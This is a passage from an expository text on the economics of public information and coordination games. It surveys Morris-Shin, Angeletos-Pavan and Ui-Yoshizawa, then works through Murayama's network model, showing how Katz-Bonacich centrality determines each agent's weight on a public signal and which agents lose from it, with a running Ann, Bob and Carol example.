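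*Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2004) models an economy in which matching others' actions is valuable because investors' returns rise when others invest. More transparency is best when this dependence is too weak to create several equilibria. When it is stronger, better public information can help the market settle on either a good equilibrium or a bad one, so ambiguity may be safer.

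In Hellwig's (2005) model, as Angeletos and Pavan describe it, firms set prices for similar but not identical products. Differences between their prices harm society as a whole, so a public signal raises welfare by reducing them. Woodford (2005) also doubted the practical relevance of Morris and Shin's result. In their reply to Svensson, Morris, Shin and Tong agreed that the welfare criterion has to suit the economic setting and that models that take the spread of actions into account lead to different conclusions.

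The accuracy criterion is most plausible where matching is purely a contest, as among traders who try to outguess one another. Angeletos and Pavan note that even there, nobody has yet properly derived such a payoff from a market imperfection. The criterion is less plausible for a firm whose prices must fit those of its suppliers, since a mismatch hurts the firm without benefiting anyone else.

Morris and Shin also show that their agents' behaviour can arise without their welfare measure. In Lucas and Phelps's older model of separate island markets, prices follow the same best-reply rule, with the money supply as the state, but the accuracy criterion has no clear counterpart. They argue that the distance between prices and the money supply may still matter if people use prices to learn about future financial conditions.

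Public signals look even worse if welfare is measured only by how far the average action lies from the state, which might be all a central bank cares about. In a very large population, private errors cancel out, so without a public signal the average action equals the state. Any imprecise public signal that agents use moves the average away from the state, even if r is zero.

### How much coordination is best?

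Angeletos and Pavan put these cases into one framework, which covers large populations of identical agents with quadratic payoffs, whether the agents want to match or to differ. It compares two kinds of variation in their actions. The shared error causes volatility, the movement of the average action away from the level agents would choose with full information. Private errors cause dispersion, the spread of individual actions around the average. In the games above, volatility is b²/τ_y and dispersion is (1 − b)²/τ_x. Putting more weight on the public signal lowers dispersion but passes a larger share of that signal's error into the average action.

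If society puts weight V on volatility and D on dispersion, the best value of b is τ_y/(τ_y + (V/D)τ_x). Agents would choose this weight by themselves if their coordination motive were

r* = 1 − V/D.

Angeletos and Pavan call r* the socially optimal degree of coordination. For Morris and Shin's payoff, the weights V and D are equal and r* is zero, so any wish to match is excessive. Without the term in S, V/D is 1 − r, so r* equals r. For the payoff in the first section, V/D is (1 − r)/(1 + r), so r* is 2r/(1 + r), or 0.86 when r is 0.75.

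They then split the effect of information into accuracy and commonality. Accuracy is the precision of each agent's estimate, τ_x + τ_y in the present model. Commonality is the correlation between different agents' estimation errors, 1 − γ. A more precise public signal raises both, while more precise private signals raise accuracy and lower commonality.

If agents would reach the best outcome with full information, greater accuracy always helps. Greater commonality also helps if r is positive and r* is at least as large as r, so a more precise public signal can't do harm in that case. If r* is below r, greater commonality may do harm, as in Morris and Shin's model. When r* equals r, the agents already behave as a planner would want, so more information of either kind helps, for the same reason that it helps a team with the best joint rule.

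In the investment economy, investors coordinate too little. Each unit invested returns (1 − a)θ + aK, where K is average investment and a lies between 0 and ½, and investing k costs k²/2. An investor's coordination motive is a, but the optimal one is 2a, because she ignores how much her investment raises other people's returns. Investment would be too low even with full information. Public information still helps, because the shortfall grows with θ, so the best level of investment moves in the same direction as the level investors choose.

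Information can also do harm when agents have no wish to match each other's actions, if they would respond inefficiently to the state even when they knew it exactly. Suppose an agent earns θk − k²/2 from investing k, where θ is the state, but average investment K lowers everyone's payoff by λθK. Each agent invests her estimate of θ, and if the prior mean of θ is zero, her expected payoff is (½ − λ) times the variance of that estimate. Better information makes estimates vary more, so it does harm whenever λ exceeds ½, whether it is public or private. Angeletos and Pavan conjecture that announcements which help markets predict distortions, such as changes in firms' mark-ups, could lower welfare in this way. They think the debate on central banks has focused too much on coordination and too little on the causes of business cycles.

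### Eight types of game

Ui and Yoshizawa (2013), in *Characterizing Social Value of Information*, worked out exactly when public or private information raises or lowers welfare in symmetric games with quadratic payoffs and normal signals. They write welfare as a weighted sum of two quantities. One is the covariance between two agents' actions, which measures shared variation. The other is the variance of one agent's action minus that covariance, which measures unshared variation. Making either public or private signals more precise always increases shared variation but can reduce unshared variation.

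Call the weight on shared variation η and the weight on unshared variation ζ. When η is positive and ζ is not negative, the type of game depends on the number

T = (1 − r)ζ/η,

where r is again the slope of an agent's best reply and is negative if agents want to differ. If T is at most 1.5, both kinds of information always help. Between 1.5 and 2, public information can do harm but private information cannot. Above 2, both can. Other signs of η and ζ give the remaining types, for a total of eight.

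| Type | More precise public signal | More precise private signals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +I | Always helps | Always helps | Profits of two firms that choose how much of the same product to make |
| +II | Can do harm | Always helps | Morris and Shin's game with r above ½ |
| +III | Can do harm | Can do harm | Profits of four or more firms that choose how much of the same product to make |
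| +IV | Always does harm | Can do harm | Any game in which welfare depends only on unshared variation and rises with it |
| −I | Always does harm | Always does harm | Three or more people who pay for a public good of uncertain cost |
| −IV | Always helps | Can do harm | Profits of firms that set prices under an uncertain common cost, when each firm's sales depend strongly on the others' prices |

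Types −II and −III are the reverse of +II and +III, with help and harm exchanged.

In Morris and Shin's game, T equals 1 + r. It exceeds 1.5 when r exceeds one half, consistent with their own calculation, and it never reaches 2, so private information cannot do harm in that game. In the output game, the type depends on whose welfare one counts. With four or more firms, better information can lower total profits, but it always raises the sum of profits and consumers' gains.

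In the public-good game, everyone enjoys the good, but each contributor compares only her own benefit with the cost of contributing. With full information and n people, the total contribution therefore responds to a change in that cost n times as strongly as would be best for welfare. With two people, the response is twice the best one and information makes no difference to welfare, while with three or more the response is stronger still and information does harm. In Morris and Shin's game, too, information helped when the response was less than twice the best one and did harm when it was more.

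Ui and Yoshizawa also showed that more precise private information can lower total profits in large markets, whether firms choose quantities or prices. This corrected Angeletos and Pavan's conclusion that such information always raises total profits in these markets.

### Identical motives on a network

For the first section's payoff, where a single coordination motive r is spread evenly over all the other agents, T is 1 − r. This is always below 1.5, so the game is of type +I and a public signal always raises the total payoff.

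The result does not require everyone to be linked to everyone else. In any regular network with out-degree r, all agents put the same weight b on the public signal, by the formula derived above. Each agent's expected loss is

(1 − r)b²/τ_y + (1 + r)(1 − b)²/τ_x.

The equilibrium weight satisfies (1 − r)b/τ_y = (1 − b)/τ_x, and substituting this gives

(1 − b)(1 + r(1 − b))/τ_x.

Without a public signal, b is zero and the loss is (1 + r)/τ_x. As the signal becomes more precise, b rises and the loss falls. Both thresholds have disappeared, so having the signal always helps, as does improving it. Every agent gains, whatever the pattern of links, and so Murayama finds that nobody can lose unless out-degrees differ.

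Bob and Carol form such a network by themselves, since each has an out-degree of 0.95. With τ_x = 19 and τ_y = 1, they put 51% of the weight on the public signal. The signal raises the expected squared distance between each one's action and the state from 0.053 to 0.275, so it does great harm by the accuracy criterion. But it lowers the expected squared distance between their two actions from 0.105 to 0.025, which matters much more to them, so each one's expected loss falls from 0.103 to 0.038. When Ann joins, nothing changes for Bob and Carol, because neither wants to match her. But her out-degree is only 0.2, so the network is no longer regular and the guarantee does not cover her.

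## How much weight does each agent on a network give the public signal?

Whether Ann gains from the public signal depends on how much weight she and Bob each give it. On an irregular network, this weight differs from agent to agent, and each agent's weight depends on the weights of the agents she wants to match. Murayama solves for all the weights at once and finds that an agent's weight on the public signal equals her centrality times 1 − γ, the weight the signal warrants as evidence about the state.

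### From best replies to weights

Suppose every agent j plays a_j = b_j y + (1 − b_j)x_j. Since agent i's best guess of x_j is her own estimate of the state, she expects j to play

E_i[a_j] = b_j y + (1 − b_j)[(1 − γ)y + γx_i],

which puts a weight of 1 − γ + γb_j on y. Her best action is an average of her estimate of the state, with weight 1 − d_i, and her guesses of other agents' actions, with weights g_ij. Every item in this average puts at least 1 − γ on y, and the guess of j's action adds a further γb_j. In equilibrium, agent i's own weight must equal the result:

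b_i = 1 − γ + γ Σ_j g_ij b_j.

There is one such equation for each agent. In matrix form they read (I − γG)b = (1 − γ)1, where b is the list of weights, 1 is a list of ones and I is the identity matrix. Dividing by 1 − γ gives b_i = (1 − γ)c_i, where

c_i = 1 + γ Σ_j g_ij c_j.

The number c_i is agent i's Katz-Bonacich centrality. It is at least one, and it is higher if she has strong motives to match agents whose own centrality is high.

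In the running example, α = 0.2, β = 0.95 and γ = 0.95, with τ_x = 19 and τ_y = 1 as before. Bob's centrality is 1 + 0.9025c_C and Carol's is 1 + 0.9025c_B, so both equal 1/(1 − 0.9025) = 10.26. Ann's is 1 + 0.19 × 10.26 = 2.95. The last column of the table shows the action each of them takes when the private reading is 10 and the public reading is 20.

| | Centrality | Weight on the public signal | Action |
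|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone who cares only about the state** | 1 | 5% | 10.5 |
| **Ann** | 2.95 | 15% | 11.5 |
| **Bob** | 10.26 | 51% | 15.1 |
| **Carol** | 10.26 | 51% | 15.1 |

Ann estimates both the state and Bob's private signal at 10.5, so she expects him to play 0.513 × 20 + 0.487 × 10.5 = 15.4. Her best action is then 0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 15.4 = 11.5.

### Why there is exactly one solution

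Suppose two different lists of weights solved the equations, and let D be the largest difference between any agent's two weights. For the agent with that difference, the equation implies that D is at most γ times a weighted sum of her neighbours' differences. None of those exceeds D, so D is at most γd_i D. Because γd_i is below one, D must be zero, so the equations have at most one solution. Since they are linear and there are as many of them as unknowns, they have exactly one. A similar argument shows that every weight lies between 1 − γ and one.

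So far each agent's two weights have added up to one by assumption. To see that they must, let s_j be the sum of agent j's weights in some linear equilibrium. If both of agent i's signals were one unit higher, her estimate of the state would be one unit higher and her guess of a_j would be s_j higher, so

s_i = 1 − d_i + Σ_j g_ij s_j.

Setting every sum to one solves these equations, and the same argument about the largest distance rules out any other solution.

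This leaves open whether agents could also settle on rules that are not linear. Murayama (2020) ruled this out in an earlier version of the model, *Social Value of Information in Networked Economies*, where agents start with a normal prior instead of a uniform one. The proof starts with the best reply, replaces each expected action in it with the best reply behind that action, and repeats this indefinitely. Because out-degrees are below one, the part that still refers to actions shrinks to zero, leaving only beliefs about the state. Every equilibrium in which actions have finite variance therefore has the same weights. In that version, everyone knows the mean of the prior, so it works like another public signal, and agents multiply the weight it deserves by their centrality too.

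### Following the chains

The same repeated substitution shows what centrality adds up. Replacing each c_j in the formula by its own formula, over and over, gives

c_i = 1 + γ Σ_j g_ij + γ² Σ_j Σ_k g_ij g_jk + …

The second term covers agent i's own motives and the third covers her neighbours' motives. A chain from i to j to k has strength g_ij × g_jk, so it is strong only if both links are. Ann relies on the public signal because Bob does, and Bob and Carol each rely on it because the other does. Chains that start from any of the three therefore go back and forth between Bob and Carol without end.

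The next table shows the weights that result when the sum stops at a given chain length. The three agents would reach the same weights by adjusting in rounds, if each began by playing their best estimate of the state and then repeatedly chose the best reply to the others' latest rules.

| Longest chain counted | Bob's and Carol's weight | Ann's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 links | 5% | 5% |
| 1 link | 9.5% | 6% |
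| 2 links | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| 10 links | 35% | 11% |
| 20 links | 45% | 13% |
| No limit | 51% | 15% |

The rounds are only a way of calculating, because the agents all act once, at the same time. *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (2020) points out that, in a related game, beliefs about beliefs form a hierarchy that people hold at a single moment, not a process of learning. The table does show how much reasoning the equilibrium requires. About half of the weight Bob puts on the public signal comes from chains of seven links or more, so players who thought only two or three steps ahead would put far less weight on it.

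Without the loop between Bob and Carol, the weights would be much smaller. If Carol cared only about the state, she would put 5% on the public signal, Bob 9.5% and Ann 6.8%, even though Ann's and Bob's own motives would be unchanged.

### Why private precision sets the discount

γ describes the signals, but it also determines how quickly the chains lose importance. This is because each further step in the previous section's series of guesses about other people's guesses multiplies the weight on an agent's private signal by γ, so the weight falls from γ to γ², then to γ³, and so on. The same series applies on a network. Because all private signals are equally precise, the weight depends only on the number of steps, not on whose beliefs come in between.

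Suppose Ann at first cares only about the state. Her action is then her estimate of the state, which puts weight γ on her private signal. If she acquires a motive of strength g towards someone who cares only about the state, a share g of her action shifts from her own estimate to her guess of that person's estimate. Her weight on her private signal falls by g(γ − γ²), or (1 − γ)γg, and her weight on the public signal rises by the same amount. If that person in turn acquires a motive of strength h towards a third, a share gh of Ann's action shifts again, to her guess of the second person's guess of the third's estimate. Her weight on the public signal then rises by a further gh(γ² − γ³), or (1 − γ)γ²gh. These gains, divided by 1 − γ, are the terms of the centrality formula. Each extra link adds a factor of γ because each successive guess puts less weight on the private signal, which leaves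 less to shift to the public one.

A precise public signal therefore makes long chains unimportant. Everyone follows such a signal whatever their motives, so Ann hardly needs to consider whom Bob wants to match. If the signal is imprecise, Bob follows it closely only if he has a strong reason to, so his motives matter a great deal to her.

| γ | Deserved weight | Bob's centrality | Bob's weight | Ann's centrality | Ann's weight |
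|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.9 | 95% | 1.2 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 4.2 | 83% | 1.7 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 10.3 | 51% | 2.9 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 16.8 | 17% | 4.3 | 4% |

As the public signal becomes less precise, every agent gives it less weight, but that weight becomes a larger multiple of the weight that someone who cared only about the state would give it. At γ = 0.99, Bob's weight is about seventeen times as large as that person's.

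### Central agents are the ones who want to match

Agent i's centrality, c_i, depends only on chains that start from agent i, so it doesn't measure how popular she is. If a hundred more newcomers wanted to match Bob as Ann does, his in-degree would rise by 20, but his centrality would stay at 10.26. *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* instead uses eigenvector centrality, which gives an agent a high score if agents with high scores care about her.

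The technical meaning of "centrality" differs most clearly from the everyday one in a leader-follower network, where one leader cares only about the state and everybody else wants to match the leader. The leader has a centrality of one, the lowest possible, and all the followers have higher centrality. Murayama considered this confusing enough to use another name in the 2020 paper, the "total coordination motive", which is centrality minus one.

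Chains in a leader-follower network stop after one link, so a follower with motive g has a centrality of 1 + γg, which is always below two. With g = 0.95, she puts a weight of 9.5% on the public signal. Bob has the same out-degree but puts 51% on it, because the person he wants to match also wants to match him.

The 2020 paper generalizes this with the idea of a cohesive group. A group is ε-cohesive if each member's motives towards the other members add up to at least ε. Every member of such a group has a centrality of at least

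1/(1 − γε).

To see why, take the member with the lowest centrality, c. Her motives towards the other members add up to at least ε, and each of those members has a centrality of at least c, so c ≥ 1 + γεc, which rearranges to give the bound.

Bob and Carol form a 0.95-cohesive group and meet the bound exactly, because neither cares about anyone outside it. The bound does not depend on the size of the group, so a pair is enough. It rises steeply as ε approaches one. At γ = 0.95, it is 1.9 for ε = 0.5, 4.2 for ε = 0.8 and 16.8 for ε = 0.99, where members put at least 84% of the weight on a signal that deserves 5%. An outsider who wants to match a member also gives the signal extra weight, though less than the members do. Ann's only coordination motive, 0.2 towards Bob, nearly triples her weight on the signal, whereas the same motive towards someone who cared only about the state would raise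 it from 5% to 6%.

By the accuracy criterion, the deserved weight is best, so agent i gives the public signal (1 − γ)(c_i − 1) too much weight. Murayama (2025), in *Social Value of Public Information in Large Network Games*, likewise finds that agents in large networks rely too heavily on public information, in proportion to their centrality. The previous section showed that a public signal leaves agents further from the state than no signal would if they give it more than twice the deserved weight. On a network, every agent whose centrality exceeds two gives it that much. These agents include Bob, Carol and Ann, but never a follower whose leader cares only about the state.

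### Networks that produce the same behaviour

In a regular network, everyone puts the same weight on the public signal, whatever the pattern of links, because everyone has the same centrality. If every out-degree is d, the one-link chains that start from any agent add up to d, the two-link chains to d², and so on, because each added link multiplies the total by d. Each agent's centrality is therefore 1/(1 − γd). Bob and Carol by themselves behave exactly like a thousand agents who each spread a motive of 0.95 evenly over all the others, or like a ring in which each agent wants to match only the next one. In the 2020 paper, this equivalence is used to extend results about large uniform populations to every regular network.

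Irregular networks can be equivalent too. Two networks lead to the same behaviour at every level of precision if and only if, for each agent, the chains of any given length have the same total strength in both. For example, Bob and Carol have chains of the same strength, so Ann could shift her motive from Bob to Carol, or split it between them, without changing how any of the three use their signals.

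All this assumes that private signals are equally precise. If Bob's signal were more precise than Carol's, it would matter to Ann which of them she wanted to match, and chains of equal strength would no longer be interchangeable. Murayama notes that such differences in information can widen or narrow the differences in behaviour that the network causes.

### When someone wants to be different

The equations also allow negative motives, for agents who want their actions to differ from a neighbour's. The equations still have a single solution if the absolute values of each agent's motives add up to less than one. A chain then raises the weight on the public signal if it has an even number of negative links, and lowers it if the number is odd.

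Suppose Ann wants to differ from Bob, with a motive of −0.2, and nothing else changes. Her centrality becomes 1 − 0.19 × 10.26 = −0.95, so her weight on the public signal is about −5%. A high public reading is evidence that the state is high, but it now makes her lower her action because she expects Bob to overreact to it.

Suppose instead that Bob wants to differ from Carol, with a motive of −0.95, and that Carol cares only about the state. Bob then gives the public signal a weight of only 0.5%. Ann still wants to differ from him, but avoiding the signal no longer helps her do so. Her weight is 4.9%, compared with 4.1% if Bob cared only about the state. The chain from Ann to Bob to Carol has two negative links, and its effect almost cancels that of the link from Ann to Bob.

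*Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2019) describes the same alternation in games where a planner changes people's incentives to act. If neighbours' actions reinforce each other, encouraging one person encourages her neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. If the actions are substitutes, encouraging one person discourages her neighbours, which may encourage their own neighbours.

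### An older result about effort

The link between equilibrium and centrality comes from Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*. They study players who choose how much effort to make, for instance in crime or in joint research, when a neighbour's effort makes a player's own effort more worthwhile. In the simplest version of their game, player i chooses effort e_i and receives

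e_i − e_i²/2 + δ Σ_j g_ij e_i e_j,

where δ measures how strongly neighbours' efforts raise the return to her own. Her best effort is 1 + δ Σ_j g_ij e_j. This is the centrality equation with δ in place of γ, so in equilibrium her effort equals her centrality. The measure itself is older. The sociologist Phillip Bonacich proposed it in 1987 as an index of influence or power, building on work by Leo Katz from 1953, and Ballester and colleagues gave it a basis in what people would choose to do.

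The players in their model know everything relevant, the discount factor comes from their payoffs, and the network determines how much effort they make. In Murayama's game, agents who knew the state would all choose the action that matches it, whatever the network. The network matters only because they are uncertain about the state. It determines which signal they trust, and the discount factor comes from the precision of the signals. Several authors had already extended the effort result to players with incomplete information, and Myatt and Wallace (2019) found a similar ranking of agents in a model where they choose what information to acquire. Murayama claims to be the first to connect an agent's centrality with how public the information she relies on is.

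Ballester and colleagues also asked which player's removal would reduce total effort most. This "key player" is not always the most central one. In their example, one player connects two groups of five, and everyone within a group is linked to everyone else in it. With a discount factor of 0.2, the connecting player has a centrality of 8.33 and her neighbors have 9.17. Removing her still reduces total effort more than removing one of them, because it cuts the chains between the groups.

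Bob and Carol are equally central, but a similar calculation distinguishes them. If Carol left, Bob would put 5% weight on the public signal and Ann 6%. If Bob left, Ann and Carol would both drop to 5%, because neither would have anyone they wanted to match. This measure makes Bob the key player, by a small margin.

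## Which agents lose from a public signal, and why?

In the running example, Ann loses from the public signal, while Bob and Carol gain. Bob follows the signal so closely that his action strays far from the state. Ann wants her action to be close to both his action and the state, so she is worse off the further apart they are. Murayama showed that an agent in any network loses exactly when her centrality is low enough compared with the centralities of the neighbours she wants to match.

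### What happens to Ann, Bob and Carol

The figures below are in units of 1/τ_x, the variance of a private signal's error. Dividing them by 19 converts them to the scale used in the earlier sections. As before, α = 0.2, β = 0.95 and γ = 0.95.

| | Without the public signal | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's mean squared distance from the state | 1 | 5.23 |
| Ann's mean squared distance from the state | 1 | 1.14 |
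| Mean squared gap between Ann and Bob | 2 | 3.50 |
| Mean squared gap between Bob and Carol | 2 | 0.47 |
| **Ann's payoff** | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| **Bob's payoff, and Carol's** | −1.95 | −0.71 |

Ann puts weight 0.8 on the state and 0.2 on Bob, so her payoff with the signal is −(0.8 × 1.14 + 0.2 × 3.50) = −1.61. She loses because the signal leaves her farther from both the state and Bob. Bob and Carol each gain 1.24 because the smaller gap between them matters to them far more than their greater distance from the state.

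Ann and Bob move further apart even though they follow the same public signal, because Bob puts 51% of the weight on it and Ann only 15%. If the public reading is ten units too high, it moves Bob up by about five units and Ann by one and a half. Errors in the public signal, which they share, now contribute 2.54 to the gap between them, while the contribution of their private errors falls from 2 to 0.96. In the 2020 paper, Murayama splits the gap into these two parts. More precise public information always reduces the private part, and the shared part is zero for two agents with equal weights, such as Bob and Carol.

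### The condition for a loss

The condition follows from an agent's choice of weight when she takes the other agents' weights as given. Suppose agent i puts weight b on the public signal, and let m_j be agent j's mean squared distance from the state. In units of 1/τ_x, the public error has variance γ/(1 − γ), so agent i's own distance is

m_i = (1 − b)² + b²γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − 2b + b²/(1 − γ).

Her mean squared gap to agent j is m_i + m_j minus twice the covariance of their errors. Only the public error is common to both, so the covariance is bb_jγ/(1 − γ). Since her weights on the state and on the other agents add up to one, her expected loss is

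m_i + Σ_j g_ij m_j − 2b(γ/(1 − γ)) Σ_j g_ij b_j.

In equilibrium b_j = (1 − γ)c_j, which turns the last term into 2bγ Σ_j g_ij c_j. By the definition of centrality, this is 2b(c_i − 1). The loss is therefore

1 + Σ_j g_ij m_j − 2c_i b + b²/(1 − γ).

It is smallest at b = (1 − γ)c_i, the equilibrium weight, where it equals

1 + Σ_j g_ij m_j − (1 − γ)c_i².

Without the public signal, every m_j is 1 and the loss is 1 + d_i. With it, m_j is 1 + (1 − γ)c_j(c_j − 2). The signal therefore changes agent i's payoff by

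(1 − γ)[c_i² − Σ_j g_ij c_j(c_j − 2)],

and she loses exactly when

c_i² < Σ_j g_ij c_j(c_j − 2).

When both sides are multiplied by 1 − γ, the left side is what agent i gains by using the signal instead of ignoring it, given how everyone else behaves, and the right side is the harm or benefit to her from her neighbours' changed behaviour. The left side is always positive. A neighbour with centrality below two moves closer to the state, which helps her, while one with centrality above two moves away from it, causing harm that grows roughly with the square of that centrality.

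For Ann, the left side is 2.95² = 8.69 and the right side is 0.2 × 10.26 × 8.26 = 16.94. Multiplying both by 0.05 gives a gain of 0.43 from using the signal and a loss of 0.85 from Bob's behaviour, for a net loss of 0.41. For Bob, the left side is 105.2 and the right side is 80.4, so he gains overall.

### Who cannot lose

The condition confirms that nobody loses in a regular network. When all agents have the same out-degree d and centrality c, its right side is dc(c − 2), which is always smaller than c² because d is below one. A loss therefore requires unequal out-degrees.

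By the same reasoning, any agent who is at least as central as each of her neighbours gains from a public signal, because each c_j(c_j − 2) is then below c_i² and the weights g_ij add up to less than one. The most central agent in a network always meets this condition, so she gains, and a public signal can never hurt everybody.

But they are not sufficient. In a leader-follower network, the leader's centrality is one, so c(c − 2) is −1 and the right side of a follower's condition is negative. Followers gain from their own use of the signal. They also gain from the leader's use of it, because the leader uses it only to bring its action closer to the state.

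Ann can lose from the signal even when Bob also wants to match her. Suppose that Ann and Bob want to match each other with strength 0.04, while Bob and Carol keep their mutual motive of 0.95. All motives are now mutual, but the out-degrees are still very unequal, at 0.04 for Ann, 0.99 for Bob and 0.95 for Carol. Ann's centrality is 1.40 and Bob's is 10.54, and the signal lowers Ann's payoff by 0.08.

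### Why doesn't Ann just ignore the signal?

Ann can ignore the public signal and play her private one, but Bob would still follow the public signal, and her payoff would fall from −1.61 in equilibrium to −2.05. If she copied Bob's weight on the public signal, she would stay close to him but end up as far from the state as he is, for a payoff of −4.28. Her equilibrium weight of 15% is the best she can do.

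If the signal reaches Bob and Carol first and Ann later, Ann's payoff falls from −1.20 to −2.05 when they receive it and rises to −1.61 when she does. All the harm therefore comes from the first step. The second step improves only Ann's information, so Neyman's guarantee applies to it. Ann gains from this step even in the ordinary comparison of two separate games, because Bob and Carol don't react to what she knows.

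The 2020 paper gives an example in which Ann learns nothing about the state from the public signal. She and Bob know the state exactly, and only Carol is unsure of it. Without a public signal, Bob sets his action equal to the state, so Ann can match both perfectly. When there is a public signal, Carol gives it some weight because her own information is imperfect. Bob then moves towards it to stay near Carol, although he knows exactly how wrong it is. Murayama gives no figures, but with the motives of the running example and Carol's private signal as before, Carol puts 35% of the weight on the public signal and Bob moves a third of the way from the state towards it. Ann still knows the state and predicts Bob's action correctly, but she can no longer match both, so her payoff falls from zero to −0.34.

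### Is it the information or the shared error?

Bob and Carol learn more about the state from the public signal, and each also learns what the other has seen. To separate the two effects, Murayama compares the public signal with an arrangement in which Ann and Bob still see y, but Carol sees a different signal, z, which is as precise as y and has an error independent of all other errors. Everyone still knows as much about the state as before, so the only change is that Carol no longer shares a signal with Ann and Bob.

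Bob now has no reason to overweight y. Carol's two signals are related to his only through the state, so his best guess of her action is his best estimate of the state. Carol reasons likewise, so both play their estimates, each putting 5% of the weight on their extra signal. Ann puts 5.95% on y, slightly more than its precision warrants, because Bob has seen it too.

| | No extra signal | Carol's signal has its own error | All three see y |
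|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's weight on y | – | 5% | 51% |
| Bob's mean squared distance from the state | 1 | 0.95 | 5.23 |
| Mean squared gap between Ann and Bob | 2 | 1.79 | 3.50 |
| Ann's payoff | −1.20 | −1.12 | −1.61 |
| Bob's payoff | −1.95 | −1.85 | −0.71 |

Ann now gains 0.08, whereas she lost 0.41 with the public signal. Each agent's information has the same precision in both cases, so better knowledge of the state cannot explain her loss. She loses from the public signal because Bob and Carol share an error and can coordinate on it. Bob and Carol strongly prefer the public signal for the same reason, since each gains only 0.10 when their errors are separate.

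Sharing can help Ann, however, if Bob and Carol only moderately want to match each other. Bob then relies a little more on a signal that Ann has also seen, which makes him easier for her to match. With α and γ unchanged, Ann prefers that Carol see y as long as β is below about 0.77. Between 0.77 and 0.87, she would rather Carol saw z, but the public signal is still better for her than none. The public signal leaves her worse off than before only when β exceeds 0.87.

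### When is harm possible?

A public signal harms Ann only if it is imprecise compared with the private signals, Bob and Carol have a very strong motive to coordinate with each other, and Ann has a fairly weak motive to coordinate with Bob. The first two requirements follow from a short calculation.

Write t for the amount by which Ann's centrality exceeds one, so that t = γαc_B. Her condition for a loss is then (1 + t)² < (t/γ)(c_B − 2), or

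c_B − 2 > γ(t + 2 + 1/t).

The sum t + 1/t is never less than 2, and it equals 2 when t = 1. Ann can therefore lose only if Bob's centrality exceeds 2 + 4γ. But his centrality is 1/(1 − γβ), which is always below 1/(1 − γ) because β is below one. Both can be true only if

1/(1 − γ) > 2 + 4γ,

which simplifies to 4γ² − 2γ − 1 > 0, or γ > (1 + √5)/4 ≈ 0.81. If γ is above this threshold, some values of α and β do harm Ann, and Murayama shows that the harmful set grows as γ rises.

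The threshold exists because nobody puts more than 100% of the weight on the public signal. At γ = 0.8, the signal warrants 20% of the weight, so even someone who cared almost only about matching others could give it at most five times that much. Ann would lose only if Bob gave it more than 5.2 times the warranted weight, so she can't lose. At γ = 0.95, the limit is 20 times, well above the level at which Ann would lose.

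The calculation also works for an agent with several neighbours, if the most central of them takes Bob's place. So in a network of this kind, of any size, nobody loses unless γ exceeds 0.81, which means that private signals are more than 4.24 times as precise as the public one. This requirement is stricter than under Morris and Shin's accuracy criterion, where a public signal almost as precise as a private one could still be worse than none. Svensson's objection, that central banks usually know more than private agents do, is therefore stronger here. The figure of 4.24 assumes that all private signals are equally precise. If Bob and Carol knew the state almost exactly, Ann could lose once her own private signal was more than three times as precise as the public one.

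The motive between Bob and Carol has to be strong for Bob to overreact enough. At γ = 0.95, his centrality has to exceed 5.8, which requires a β above 0.87. The 2020 paper has a more general result about an outsider whose only coordination motive is towards a member of an ε-cohesive group. If γε is close enough to one, a more precise public signal lowers her payoff.

**Ann's own motive has to be weak, but not too weak.** The next table varies α and keeps β and γ at 0.95.

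| α | Ann's gain from using the signal | Her loss from Bob's behaviour | Net change in her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 | +0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.21 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.85 | −0.41 |
| 0.35 | 0.97 | 1.48 | −0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 2.12 | −0.39 |
| 0.8 | 3.87 | 3.39 | +0.48 |

Ann loses from the signal when α is between 0.016 and 0.67, and loses most at about 0.34. When α is almost zero, she hardly cares where Bob goes and benefits from knowing more about the state. As α rises, her loss from Bob's behaviour grows in proportion to α, while her gain from using the signal grows slowly at first and then faster, because it depends on the square of her centrality. When α is large, she cares so much about matching Bob that she follows the signal nearly as closely as he does, and like Carol she finds him easier to match than before.

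However, Ann can lose even if she cares mostly about Bob, when the public signal is very imprecise and the core is very tightly knit. For example, with γ = 0.99 and β = 0.99, she loses even at α = 0.9.

### Would a better signal help her?

As in Morris and Shin's model, a public signal can be worse than no signal even though making it more precise would help. The table shows how the signal changes Ann's payoff at different levels of public precision, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.95.

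| Private precision divided by public precision | γ | Change in Ann's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.99 | −0.31 |
| 32 | 0.97 | −0.46 |
| 19 | 0.95 | −0.41 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.80 | +0.19 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.73 |

An extremely imprecise signal does little harm because even Bob gives it little weight. As the signal becomes more precise, the weight Bob gives it rises faster than Ann's, and the two move apart. Murayama proved a general version of this in the 2020 paper. If private signals are precise enough, a small improvement in the public signal hurts agents whose centrality is low relative to their neighbours' and helps nearly everyone else.

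Ann loses most from the public signal when private signals are about 32 times as precise as it is. As the public signal improves past that point, its error shrinks fast enough to make up for Bob's growing reliance on it, so each improvement helps her. She would therefore benefit from a better public signal at the precision of the running example, but she would still prefer to have none until private signals were only about six times as precise. Bob and Carol prefer having the public signal at every level of precision.

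## When does a public signal lower the total payoff?

In the running example, the public signal raises the total payoff. Ann loses 0.41, in units of 1/τ_x, while Bob and Carol gain 1.24 each, so the total rises by 2.06. Now suppose more newcomers like Ann arrive, each of whom wants to match Bob with strength 0.2, and nobody wants to match any of them. Bob and Carol ignore the newcomers, so they still gain 2.47 together, while each newcomer loses 0.41. With six newcomers, counting Ann, the signal raises the total by only 0.002. With seven it lowers the total by 0.41, and with twenty by 5.77.

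Murayama suggested duplicating Ann in this way in the 2020 paper. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* gives the exact condition for any network.

### Adding up the harm by who causes it

By the previous section's formula, the public signal changes agent i's payoff by

(1 − γ)[c_i² − Σ_j g_ij c_j(c_j − 2)].

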